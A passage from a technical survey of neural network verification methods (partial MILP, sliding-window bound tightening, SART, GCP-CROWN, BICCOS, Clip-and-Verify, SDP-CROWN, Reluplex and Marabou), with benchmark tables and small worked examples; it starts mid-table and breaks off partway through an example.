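| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | not feasible | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | not feasible | 0% (2 s) |

On the five-layer networks, Hybrid MILP and refined β-CROWN are practically tied, because refined β-CROWN has time to compute full MILP bounds for almost every neuron. On the eight-layer networks it has time for only some neurons, and Hybrid MILP leaves 6 to 8 fewer images undecided. The running times are similar because Liao and colleagues chose the number of exact ReLUs so that Hybrid MILP would take about as long as refined β-CROWN on these four networks.

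On the 5×100 network, a single large MILP verified 40% of the images in an average of 6,100 seconds each, while Hybrid MILP verified 77%.

The average times understate how long the hard images take. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN leaves 22 images undecided after its 30-second run. Partial MILP settles 11 of these, spending about half an hour on each of the 22 if the averages cover all 100 images. α,β-CROWN settles only two when given a similar limit of 2,000 seconds instead. The extra time is therefore much better spent on hidden bounds, but half an hour per image is still a lot. In the network's second layer, each program keeps 200 ReLUs exact, far more than on the MNIST networks.

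They chose the first six networks because they are hard for branch and bound. Their argument is that the annual verification contest consists mostly of problems that take tens of seconds, so that verifiers have become specialised in easy problems, while many networks in real use had no special training to make them easy to verify. That is a fair reason to study hard cases, but it means that the table shows partial MILP where it has the most to offer. On the ResNet, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds and partial MILP had nothing to do. (That network also classifies only 29% of the images correctly.)

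For one MNIST image on the 6×500 network, attacks start to succeed at an ε of about 0.11. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness only up to 0.0467 in 10,000 seconds, while Partial MILP reached about 0.105. (The paper prints 1.054, which must be a misplaced decimal point, since it is far above the ε at which attacks succeed.) Each program took 1.4 seconds on average at ε = 0.035 and 44.6 seconds at ε = 0.1.

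### A window of a few layers

Partial MILP keeps the whole network up to the target neuron in its programs. The other way to shrink the programs is to include only a window of the last few layers before that neuron and describe all earlier layers by intervals. The window then moves forward one layer at a time.

The window's length strongly affects how tight the bounds are. In the small network, a program for r that includes both layers finds the true range, [0, 2]. A program that covers only the last layer uses the range [−2, 2] for both p and q but omits their shared inputs, so it returns [0, 4], the same as interval arithmetic. Encoding the ReLUs exactly doesn't help, because the error comes from leaving out the dependency between p and q.

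Huang and colleagues combined this sliding window with interval arithmetic, which gives the first bounds, then LP, which tightens them, and then MILP, which refines them with more integer variables in each round. Each window passes its tightened intervals to the next. The method also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid by enclosing the curve in a polygon whose number of segments sets the precision. Huang and colleagues report significantly tighter output ranges than the best earlier method on several benchmarks.

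*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) applies the same approach to a harder problem, global robustness. This means determining how much the output can change when the input changes by at most δ, for every possible input, not just those near one image. The programs contain two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input, with extra variables for the difference between the copies at each neuron. Each window passes on two intervals per neuron, one for its value and one for this difference.

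The method depends on the second interval to keep its limits tight. In an example with a δ of 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. The windowed method gives a limit of 0.3 with both intervals, but 1.5 with the value intervals alone, because after the first window it no longer uses the fact that the two copies are close together.

On networks that predict fuel consumption, with 8 to 32 hidden neurons, the windowed bounds were 13% to 40% larger than the exact answers. On the largest of these networks, a full MILP took 74 seconds and the windowed method took 5. With 64 neurons, the exact methods didn't finish in 24 hours, while the windowed method took 50 seconds. It took 3.5 hours on an MNIST network with 5,824 neurons. The exact answer for that network is unknown, but the proved limit was just under three times the largest change that an attack produced, so it may be quite loose.

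### Rolling-horizon tightening

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar window on local robustness, which they called rolling-horizon tightening. The method starts with interval bounds and models every unstable ReLU in the window exactly. The window covers two layers in a three-layer network, three in a five-layer one and five in a seven-layer one. Each program runs for at most 30 seconds and stops early if it settles the neuron's phase. The tightened bounds go to the next window and, at the end, to a MILP for the whole network.

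The table compares five methods of supplying bounds to that last MILP on 85 MNIST problems from the verification contest, with a total time limit of 20 minutes per problem.

| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons | Average width | Time for bounds (s) | Time for last MILP (s) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 3.5 | 709 | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 3.5 | 346 | 62 |
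| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 4.9 | 341 | 61 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| MILP, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

Both MILP methods take much longer than CROWN to compute bounds, but they make up for it with a faster final solve. Replacing CROWN with the rolling horizon adds 87 seconds of tightening and saves 281 seconds of solving. The rolling horizon also solved three problems that Zhao and colleagues describe as difficult for the best complete verifiers, including one that no complete verifier in the contest had solved.

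The window gives slightly narrower bounds than programs that include all earlier layers, probably because of the 30-second limit. Leaving out constraints can only weaken a program's exact answer, but a smaller program gets closer to its exact answer in that time, which can outweigh the loss. The window's bounds did worse when Zhao and colleagues relaxed the last MILP to an LP, giving an average lower bound of −24.77, compared with −0.64 for the bounds from all earlier layers.

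On the one problem where they varied the window's length, the method settled no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers with a two-layer window. With three layers, it settled almost as many as the programs that included everything.

The running times depend heavily on hardware. Zhao and colleagues used 512 CPU threads for the tightening, two for each of the 256 neurons in a layer, while CROWN ran on one GPU. On the 16 threads that refined β-CROWN used, the 90 seconds could become as much as 48 minutes. The rolling horizon suits someone with a computing cluster and a problem that no other method solves. With a short time limit, the faster bounding methods solved more problems, even when the rolling horizon had 512 threads.

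The method also starts from the weakest bounds in the table, although CROWN's tighter bounds took no longer to compute. Better starting bounds would tighten the first programs and settle many neurons before any solver ran. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Reusing the bounds for several questions

Spending a long time computing bounds is easier to justify if the verifier can reuse them. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) studies a case where this reuse happens naturally. Model predictive control steers a system by solving an optimisation problem at every time step, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer. A neural network can learn to imitate the controller, but the controller's guarantees don't apply to the network.

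One way to restore them is to prove that the system stays within a safe set of states. Sosnin and Tsay chain together four copies of the network, one per time step, linked by the system's linear equations. This turns a network with six layers of ten neurons into a much deeper one. A MILP then finds how far the state can move in a given direction. The verifier has to solve this problem for several directions to enclose the reachable states on all sides, but it can use the same neuron bounds each time.

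They trained 100 such networks and tested one random direction for each. The relaxation gap in the table is the relative difference between the relaxed and exact answers. Solving times are averages over the problems that every version solved within an hour.

| Source of the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time for bounds (s) | Solving time (s) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
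| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| One layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.7 | 809 | 76 |
| LP | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| LP, tighter relaxation | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

For a single direction, MILP bounds take the most total time, about 1,132 seconds, and the LP with a tighter relaxation takes the least, about 357 seconds. But each further direction adds 5.7 seconds with the MILP bounds and 272 seconds with the tighter LP bounds. On these averages, the MILP bounds are fastest for four or more directions.

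A second set of networks had one layer of 60 neurons, which made the programs shallower. Every version solved all 100 problems, and the differences between versions were smaller. The MILP bounds took 431 seconds to compute and reduced the solving time to 8 seconds, compared with 63 seconds for interval bounds. By the same calculation, the MILP bounds are the best choice only for about nineteen or more directions.

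Working one layer at a time was almost as fast as CROWN, but the results confirm that a short window makes the bounds much looser. On the deep networks, the method's gap was smaller than CROWN's but much larger than LP's. On the one-layer networks, its gap was 12,927%, compared with 850% for CROWN, because the short window ignores the strong dependence between states at successive time steps.

LP was also faster than α-CROWN here and gave tighter bounds. The reverse is true on image classifiers, where α-CROWN on a GPU has largely replaced LP bounds. The networks here are tiny, so a GPU has little to speed up, and α-CROWN ran for a fixed 20 steps, too few to reach the LP's bounds on such deep problems.

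More precise bounds helped much less with another question, how far the network's action can differ from the original controller's. For the six-layer networks, MILP bounds took 5 seconds to compute and reduced the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay think most of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the controller itself, which neuron bounds don't affect.

The paper tests each method of computing bounds separately. It suggests chaining the methods, for example by giving CROWN's bounds to the LPs or MILPs, or by using precise methods in the early layers and faster ones later, but leaves open which combination is best.

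### SART

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, come closest to that suggestion, because their verifier starts with DeepPoly's bounds. The verifier, LayerABS, has three stages:

1. DeepPoly analyses the whole network. If this proves the property, LayerABS stops.
2. LayerABS moves through the network with a window, usually of two layers. The window's ReLUs are exact, and the earlier layers keep their DeepPoly lines. Tightened bounds from each step go into the next.
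3. If the property is still open, a MILP encodes every layer exactly, which makes the verifier complete.

The second stage keeps the earlier layers' linear constraints in the program, whereas the rolling horizon reduces those layers to intervals. The constraints preserve relationships between neurons, such as p and q depending on the same inputs.

SART is a new encoding that uses fewer binary variables. It writes the ReLU as (x + |x|)/2, and a solver needs a binary variable to maximise an absolute value but not to minimise one. To compute a lower bound on a neuron, the MILP therefore needs binary variables only for the ReLUs that feed the neuron through negative weights. For an upper bound, it needs them only for those with positive weights.

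In the small network, r adds ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), both with positive weights. Minimising r needs no binary variables and maximising it needs two, so the two programs use two in total instead of four. The number of binary variables always falls by half for the layer just before the target neuron, but Xu and colleagues prove that earlier layers allow no such reduction, assuming P ≠ NP. LayerABS gets the reduction throughout the network because each layer it bounds is temporarily the last one.

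SART removes the binary variables for the ReLUs whose solution-aware score is always zero. When the solver maximises a neuron, a ReLU with a negative weight already takes its real value, so encoding it exactly changes nothing. Removing these variables therefore loses no precision, but partial MILP also removes others, which loses some.

Xu and colleagues also ran LayerABS with the standard encoding to separate the effect of the encoding from that of the bounds. The table gives the number of timeouts at a 2,000-second limit among 100 MNIST images, with the average time in brackets.

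| Network | MIPVerify | LayerABS, standard encoding | LayerABS, SART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×50 | 20 (600 s) | 15 (424 s) | 13 (396 s) |
| 5×80 | 30 (807 s) | 18 (491 s) | 17 (449 s) |
| 6×100 | 34 (925 s) | 17 (465 s) | 17 (440 s) |
| 9×100 | 33 (964 s) | 17 (472 s) | 16 (459 s) |
| 10×80 | 23 (675 s) | 12 (300 s) | 10 (282 s) |
| 9×200 | 47 (1,199 s) | 26 (812 s) | 25 (777 s) |

With the standard encoding, the method still achieved 86% to 97% of its time savings over MIPVerify. The two programs differ in more than their bounds, but the figures suggest that most of the savings come from DeepPoly and the layer-by-layer tightening, and that the new encoding adds a modest amount. The new encoding helps more on the problems that DeepPoly leaves unsolved and that finish within the time limit, where it cuts the average time by 7% to 27%.

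β-CROWN's branch and bound timed out on 41 to 55 images per network in the same tests, even on a GPU. These are again small fully connected networks without special training, the type on which Liao and colleagues also found branch and bound to be weak.

The second stage, the window, decides most of the images. On the 6×100 network, DeepPoly alone proved 32 images robust, the window proved another 49, and the complete encoding added one proof and one counterexample. The complete encoding was more useful on the smallest network, where it produced 14 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

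Xu and colleagues also tried an incomplete version that drops the complete stage, widens the window to three layers and stops each integer program after 30 seconds. It proved more images robust than the complete version on four of the six networks. On 9×200, it proved 86 in an average of 603 seconds, compared with 75 in 777 seconds. The complete version sets no time limit on individual integer programs, so a few difficult neurons can use up the 2,000 seconds before it reaches the output.

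## Passing linear constraints as well as intervals

An interval limits only one neuron, so two intervals can't express that two neurons never reach their maxima together. The rolling-horizon method loses this information at the edge of every window, even when its integer programs have found each neuron's exact range. A supplier can preserve some of it by also passing linear constraints, inequalities that involve several neurons at once.

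### Exact intervals that are not enough

In the small network, p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ each range over exactly [−2, 2], so no method can tighten their intervals. With only these intervals, a MILP that covers just the last layer gives r = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) an upper bound of 4. But p + q = 2x₁, which is at most 2, and adding the constraint p + q ≤ 2 to the MILP lowers the bound to the true maximum of 2. If both neurons are active, r = p + q ≤ 2, and if only one is active, its interval already limits r to 2.

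An LP over both layers contains the inputs, so it implies p + q ≤ 2 without being told. It still gives 3, because it relaxes each ReLU separately. A joint constraint on the two outputs removes that error:

ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) ≤ (p + q)/2 + 1.

The possible pairs (p, q) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The left side of the inequality is convex, the right side is linear, and they are equal at all four corners, so the inequality holds throughout the diamond. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives (p + q)/2 + 2. The joint constraint is tighter by 1 and gives r ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

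Bound propagation can use this constraint without an LP solver, by means of a multiplier like the one β-CROWN uses for splits. For any γ between 0 and 1,

r ≤ (1 − γ)·(ReLU(p) + ReLU(q)) + γ·((p + q)/2 + 1).

Replacing the remaining ReLUs by their upper lines gives r ≤ x₁ + 2 − γ ≤ 3 − γ. Setting γ = 0 gives CROWN's bound of 3, and setting γ = 1 gives the true maximum, 2.

### Joint constraints within a layer

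*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses such constraints in a verifier called MN-BaB. PRIMA, the incomplete verifier that relaxes several ReLUs jointly, computes linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of groups of ReLUs in the same layer. MN-BaB adds these constraints to the backward substitution with multipliers γ, then tunes γ together with the slopes α and the split multipliers β by gradient ascent on a GPU.

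MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which neurons to split. A positive γ means that the constraint is limiting the bound, so the branching rule favours neurons on which such constraints depend strongly. A second rule divides each split's expected gain by the estimated amount of computation. Splits in early layers take more computation because MN-BaB recomputes the hidden bounds in the layers after each split.

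Ferrari and colleagues tested these features on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, A with weaker regularisation and B with stronger. The table gives the share of 100 images verified, with the average time in brackets.

| Version | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| No branching, no joint constraints | 30% (0.4 s) | 58% (0.7 s) |
| No branching, joint constraints | 39% (13 s) | 61% (4 s) |
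| Older branching rule, no joint constraints | 42% (247 s) | 61% (78 s) |
| Older branching rule, joint constraints | 47% (213 s) | 63% (66 s) |
| Constraint-based rule, joint constraints | 51% (186 s) | 65% (52 s) |
| The same with cost adjustment | 55% (171 s) | 67% (38 s) |

The joint constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but with the older branching rule the average time on ResNet6-A fell by only 14%. Each case takes longer to bound, and images that time out either way probably dominate the averages. When Ferrari and colleagues added the cost adjustment to the older rule, the constraints added only two points on each network. Much of their value therefore comes from guiding the branching.

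On small networks, MN-BaB did worse than ERAN, which combines PRIMA with a MILP encoding. On the MNIST ConvSmall network, ERAN verified 73.2% of the images and MN-BaB at most 71.0%. On a deeper residual network, where the MILP encoding doesn't scale, MN-BaB verified 23%, β-CROWN 18% and ERAN 11%.

### GCP-CROWN: cuts from a MILP solver

PRIMA's constraints cover one layer at a time, but MILP solvers routinely derive constraints that link several layers. These constraints, called cutting planes or cuts, are linear inequalities that hold for every solution in which the phase variables a are 0 or 1 but exclude some solutions with fractional values of a.

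GCP-CROWN, the method introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, passes the solver's cuts to bound propagation. Bound propagation in turn supplies the neuron bounds that the solver's encoding needs. The solver, CPLEX, runs on the CPU with its branching switched off, while β-CROWN's branch and bound runs on the GPU and collects any new cuts at each step. The cuts hold for the whole input region, so they hold in every case of the search. GCP-CROWN bounds the easiest cases first, which gives the solver time to find stronger cuts for the harder ones.

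Let xᵢ be a neuron's value before the ReLU, yᵢ its output and aᵢ its phase variable. A cut may involve any neurons in the network:

Σᵢ (hᵢ·xᵢ + gᵢ·yᵢ + qᵢ·aᵢ) ≤ d.

Earlier forms of bound propagation have no place for the terms in aᵢ, because the triangle relaxation eliminates the phase variables. GCP-CROWN keeps them and computes a lower bound on an output f as follows:

1. Let each aᵢ range over [0, 1].
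2. Choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and add γ times (left side − d) to f. The added term is never positive where the cut holds, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on f.
3. Substitute backwards through the layers. At each neuron, γ·hᵢ and γ·gᵢ change the coefficients of xᵢ and yᵢ.
4. If the coefficient of yᵢ is positive, replace yᵢ by its lower line α·xᵢ, and bound any separate term in aᵢ by its worst value.
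5. If the coefficient is −C, with C > 0, bound −C·yᵢ + s·aᵢ from below, where s = γ·qᵢ.
6. At the input, take the worst point in the box. Then improve α and γ by gradient ascent.

Step 5 is the new part. The MILP encoding has two upper limits on the output, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a). Adding them with weights that sum to C, chosen so that a cancels, gives

−C·y + s·a ≥ −π·(x − l), with π = (C·u − s)/(u − l).

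Without a cut, s is 0, and this is the upper edge of the triangle. A cut that involves the neuron's phase tilts that edge. If π falls outside [0, C], the method moves it to the nearer end of the range and uses the worse of a = 0 and a = 1. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign before s, but the paper's own lemma implies a minus.)

Any α between 0 and 1 and any γ ≥ 0 give a sound bound. GCP-CROWN may not reach the best bound an LP solver could find with the same cuts, because it sets π separately for each neuron. Without cuts, GCP-CROWN reduces to β-CROWN.

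### What the solver's cuts added

*General Cutting Planes* examines 39 hard properties of the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep. CPLEX supplied an average of 1,683 cuts per property. Without branching, the cuts raised the average lower bound by 0.51 from −2.54 and proved four of the properties. More than 99% of the cuts involved several layers, and all of them involved at least one phase variable, so single-layer constraints like PRIMA's could not have expressed them.

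On the older set of 100 problems for the Base network, GCP-CROWN solved every problem, averaging 4.1 seconds and 2,581 cases. β-CROWN had averaged 118 seconds and about 80 times as many cases, but 108 of those seconds come from three problems that timed out after an hour each. It averaged about 11 seconds on the problems it solved. The cuts therefore mattered most on the few problems that branching alone could not finish in an hour.

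The improvement was smaller on CNN-B-Adv. GCP-CROWN verified 48.5% of the 200 images, averaging 58 seconds per image, while β-CROWN verified 46.5%, averaging 32 seconds. Four more images is a modest gain for almost twice the time. On CNN-A-Mix, a smaller network, the cuts raised the verified share from 41.5% to 47.5% and reduced the average time from 50 to 29 seconds.

GCP-CROWN also depends on a single commercial solver, CPLEX, because Gurobi can't export its cuts. Gurobi is usually faster on these problems, and CPLEX doesn't scale to large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports that on networks with 5 to 30 million parameters, CPLEX could not solve even the first LP within 200 seconds, so it never started generating cuts.

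### BICCOS: cuts from cases already proved

That paper's method, BICCOS, obtains its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose that the verifier proves the property in the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. In general, a proved case gives the cut

Σ aᵢ over the neurons it fixes as active − Σ aᵢ over those it fixes as inactive ≤ (number fixed as active) − 1.

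Unlike the solver's cuts, these constraints can exclude real inputs. They are safe because the verifier has already proved the property for every input they exclude, so they apply only to that property. A verifier can't reuse them for another label without a new proof. Bounds on hidden neurons computed with them may not hold over the whole region.

Such a cut is useless at first in the search tree where BICCOS finds it, because every other case already satisfies it. For example, in the small network with the property r ≤ 2.5, a tree that splits on p proves the inactive case immediately, since r = ReLU(q) ≤ 2. The resulting cut, a_p ≥ 1, adds nothing to the only remaining case, in which p is active. But a second tree that splits on q first can use it. It also proves its own inactive case and obtains a_q ≥ 1. Together, the two cuts leave only the case in which both neurons are active. There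 r = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so neither tree needs another split.

BICCOS runs several shallow trees in this way before the main search and keeps only one. During the main search, it strengthens cuts by removing splits that contributed little to the proof. If the verifier can prove the property with neuron 3 inactive and neuron 1 left free, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, which does help when neuron 1 is active. In the experiments, BICCOS tried this once per proved case during the first 40 rounds of branching, and dropped up to half of the splits whose multipliers were zero.

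The table gives the share of problems each method verified when all the methods ran on the same hardware. The automatic version adds multiple trees, CPLEX's cuts or both, depending on the problem.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, one tree | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
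| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| Base, Wide and Deep (2022) | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

On the larger networks, BICCOS's own cuts did better than those from the solver, CPLEX. On Base, Wide and Deep, where CPLEX has time to generate cuts, its cuts were much more effective, and it produced over 5,600 per problem, compared with about 150 from BICCOS. The best results on CNN-B-Adv came from the automatic version, so where the solver is fast enough, inferred cuts work better as an addition to the solver's cuts than as a replacement.

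The multiple trees improved results by half a point on each CNN-B network, and elsewhere they made no difference or made results worse, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that they bring a significant improvement. They also take 2 to 10 seconds per problem. Strengthening the cuts adds another 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems, which may not be worthwhile under a short time limit.

### Clip-and-Verify: constraints turned back into intervals

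Cuts tighten the bound on the output but usually leave the hidden-neuron bounds as they were at the start of the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) quickly updates the hidden-neuron bounds for every case in the search, using linear constraints that bound propagation has already produced.

CROWN bounds a neuron z with two linear functions of the input, one below z and one above it. In a case where z is active, the upper function must be at least zero for every input in that case. If z is inactive, the lower function must be at most zero. Each split therefore gives a linear constraint on the input with almost no extra computation. A verifier that splits the input box can also use the lower function for the output. The property is already proved wherever that function is positive, so the verifier only needs to consider inputs where it is zero or negative. Like BICCOS's cuts, this second kind of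 constraint is specific to the property.

The faster of the two algorithms, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. For a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0 and an input with gᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

xᵢ ≤ (−h − Σⱼ≠ᵢ min gⱼ·xⱼ)/gᵢ,

where each minimum is over the current box. A negative gᵢ gives a lower limit in the same way. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear functions for every hidden neuron over the smaller box. On a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again.

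Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and that a case fixes the neuron x₁ + x₂ + 1 as inactive. Then x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since neither input can be below −1, neither can be above 0, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. The neuron t = 2x₁ + x₂ could reach 3 over the old box but can't exceed 0 over the new one, so it is inactive in this case.

Complete clipping uses the constraint directly on the neuron's bound, through a multiplier β ≥ 0:

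t ≤ t − β·(x₁ + x₂ + 1) ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β| − β.

The right side is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient changes sign. Its minimum, at β = 2, is −1, which is the exact maximum of t in this case. For one constraint, the algorithm finds the best multiplier by sorting these breakpoints, without gradient steps or an LP solver. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy. When a network has many unstable neurons, the verifier applies complete clipping only to those estimated to matter most.

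On three competition benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box, both versions greatly reduced the number of cases. The table gives the total number of cases, in millions, with total time in brackets.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 (115 s) | 92.4 (99 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 (281 s) | 3.1 (151 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
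| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 (1,581 s) | 2.7 (1,194 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

On the controllers, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases but reduced the running time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, it removed 52% of the cases but took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three. Neither version changed the number of verified properties by more than one.

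On harder control problems, the verifier finished only with clipping. For a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, it ran out of time after three days without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. With a larger region to verify, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

Clipping also helps when the verifier splits ReLUs, and it can be combined with cuts. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 59.5% of the problems, BICCOS 60.5%, β-CROWN with clipping 63.0%, and BICCOS with clipping 65.5%. Tighter hidden bounds can therefore add to the benefit of cuts. On CNN-B-Adv, clipping raised the result with solver cuts from 49.5% to 51.5%, but it raised the BICCOS result by only half a point.

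### Semidefinite relaxations and SDP-CROWN

A semidefinite relaxation keeps track of how neurons vary together by adding a variable for every product of two quantities. For a neuron with value x and output y, let X, Y and Z stand for x², y² and x·y. The ReLU is then exactly

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y·(y − x) = 0,

and the last condition becomes the linear equation Y = Z. The relaxation doesn't force the new variables to equal the products. It requires only that the matrix containing them be positive semidefinite, which implies, for example, that X ≥ x².

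Neuron bounds supply the missing upper limit on X. A value x lies between l and u exactly when

(x − l)·(u − x) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and replacing x² by X gives X ≤ (l + u)·x − l·u. Without this limit, X could be arbitrarily large, and so could the ReLU's output. A real ReLU satisfies (2y − x)² = x², from which the relaxation gives y ≤ (x + √X)/2. At x = 0, the bounds [−2, 2] allow X up to 4 and y up to 1. If another method raises the lower bound to −1, X can be at most 2 and y at most 0.71. The triangle relaxation limits y to 1 and 0.67 in the same two cases, so the semidefinite relaxation is no tighter for a single ReLU.

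The advantage appears when neurons share inputs. In the small network, p² + q² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4, while the separate intervals for p and q would allow values up to 8. The relaxation keeps the limit of 4, which lowers the upper bound on r from the LP's 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves r ≤ 2.5 without branching.

A semidefinite verifier uses a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of neurons, and its solving time grows roughly with the cube. *General Cutting Planes* lists one that proved 32.8% of the images robust on CNN-B-Adv and took more than 25 hours per image.

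*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings part of this precision into bound propagation with only one extra parameter per layer. It is designed for a different kind of input region, a ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to at most ρ instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box to compute its linear bounds, but with n inputs the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

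SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN has chosen and replaces the constant term. For a weighted sum of ReLUs, with weights c and slopes g, it uses a bound of the form

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h(g, λ),

where h comes from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation over the ball. Every λ > 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can optimise λ by gradient ascent together with α. Take two neurons whose values lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero. The lines drawn for the box give

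ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The new constant is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Over the disc, the upper bound on the sum falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the sum's exact maximum. For a layer centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images in 73 seconds each. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, β-CROWN 5%, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS 6% each. Chiu and colleagues had included the ball in the integer programs that produced the cuts, but these better constraints could not make up for lines drawn over the wrong region. A much simpler method, which multiplies limits on how much each layer can stretch a change, verified 47.5% in about a second.

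That last result partly reflects the choice of networks, all of which Chiu and colleagues had retrained to limit how strongly they amplify changes. The gains don't carry over to the per-pixel regions used elsewhere in this field, because the box is the true region in those cases and CROWN's lines are already close to the best possible for each neuron. On a small fully connected MNIST network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of the images in 2.5 seconds each, fewer than β-CROWN's 36% and GCP-CROWN's 41%. The full semidefinite relaxation verified 53%, close to the 54% limit set by attacks, but took about 18 minutes per image.

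## Marabou, NeuralSAT, Luna and CoVeNN: tools built to exchange bounds

Most combinations so far join two particular methods inside one verifier, but a few tools are designed to exchange bounds. Marabou and NeuralSAT compute new bounds throughout a logical search, Luna was written to supply bounds to other verifiers, and CoVeNN passes bounds between separate runs of an ordinary verifier.

### Reluplex

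Marabou began as a new implementation of *Reluplex*, a solver by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) that extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. To prove that an output r is at most 2.5, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input with r > 2.5. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

Simplex stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. It repeatedly picks a variable that lies outside its bounds, moves it back inside, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If no other variable has room to move in the required direction, the constraints contradict each other and the search can stop. Tighter bounds leave less room, so Simplex finds contradictions sooner.

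Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, x before the ReLU and y after it, and temporarily lets y differ from max(x, 0). Once the linear constraints hold, it repairs a violated ReLU. This may break a linear constraint, which it then has to fix before repairing the next ReLU. Only when these repairs don't lead to an answer does it split a neuron into two cases, one where x has a lower bound of 0 and one where x has an upper bound of 0. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, point out that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, in which the solver checks whether a relaxed problem has a solution instead of computing a bound on the output.

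Delaying the splits let Reluplex prove properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### One round of the search in Marabou

The first version of Marabou did little reasoning about the network as a whole. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new component that stores the network's layers and can run seven kinds of analysis, from interval arithmetic to MILP bounds. By default, it runs DeepPoly every time the search reaches a new state, starting from the latest bounds, and passes the results straight back to the search. β-CROWN, by contrast, usually computes its hidden bounds once, at the root.

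This example of one round adds a third hidden neuron, m = −x₁, to the small network from the first section and sets the output to s = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) + ReLU(m). The true maximum of s is 2. To prove that s is always below 2.2, the solver searches for an input with s ≥ 2.2.

1. **Bounds arrive.** The neurons p and q lie in [−2, 2] and m lies in [−1, 1], so all three are unstable. DeepPoly gives s an upper bound of 3, which doesn't rule out 2.2.
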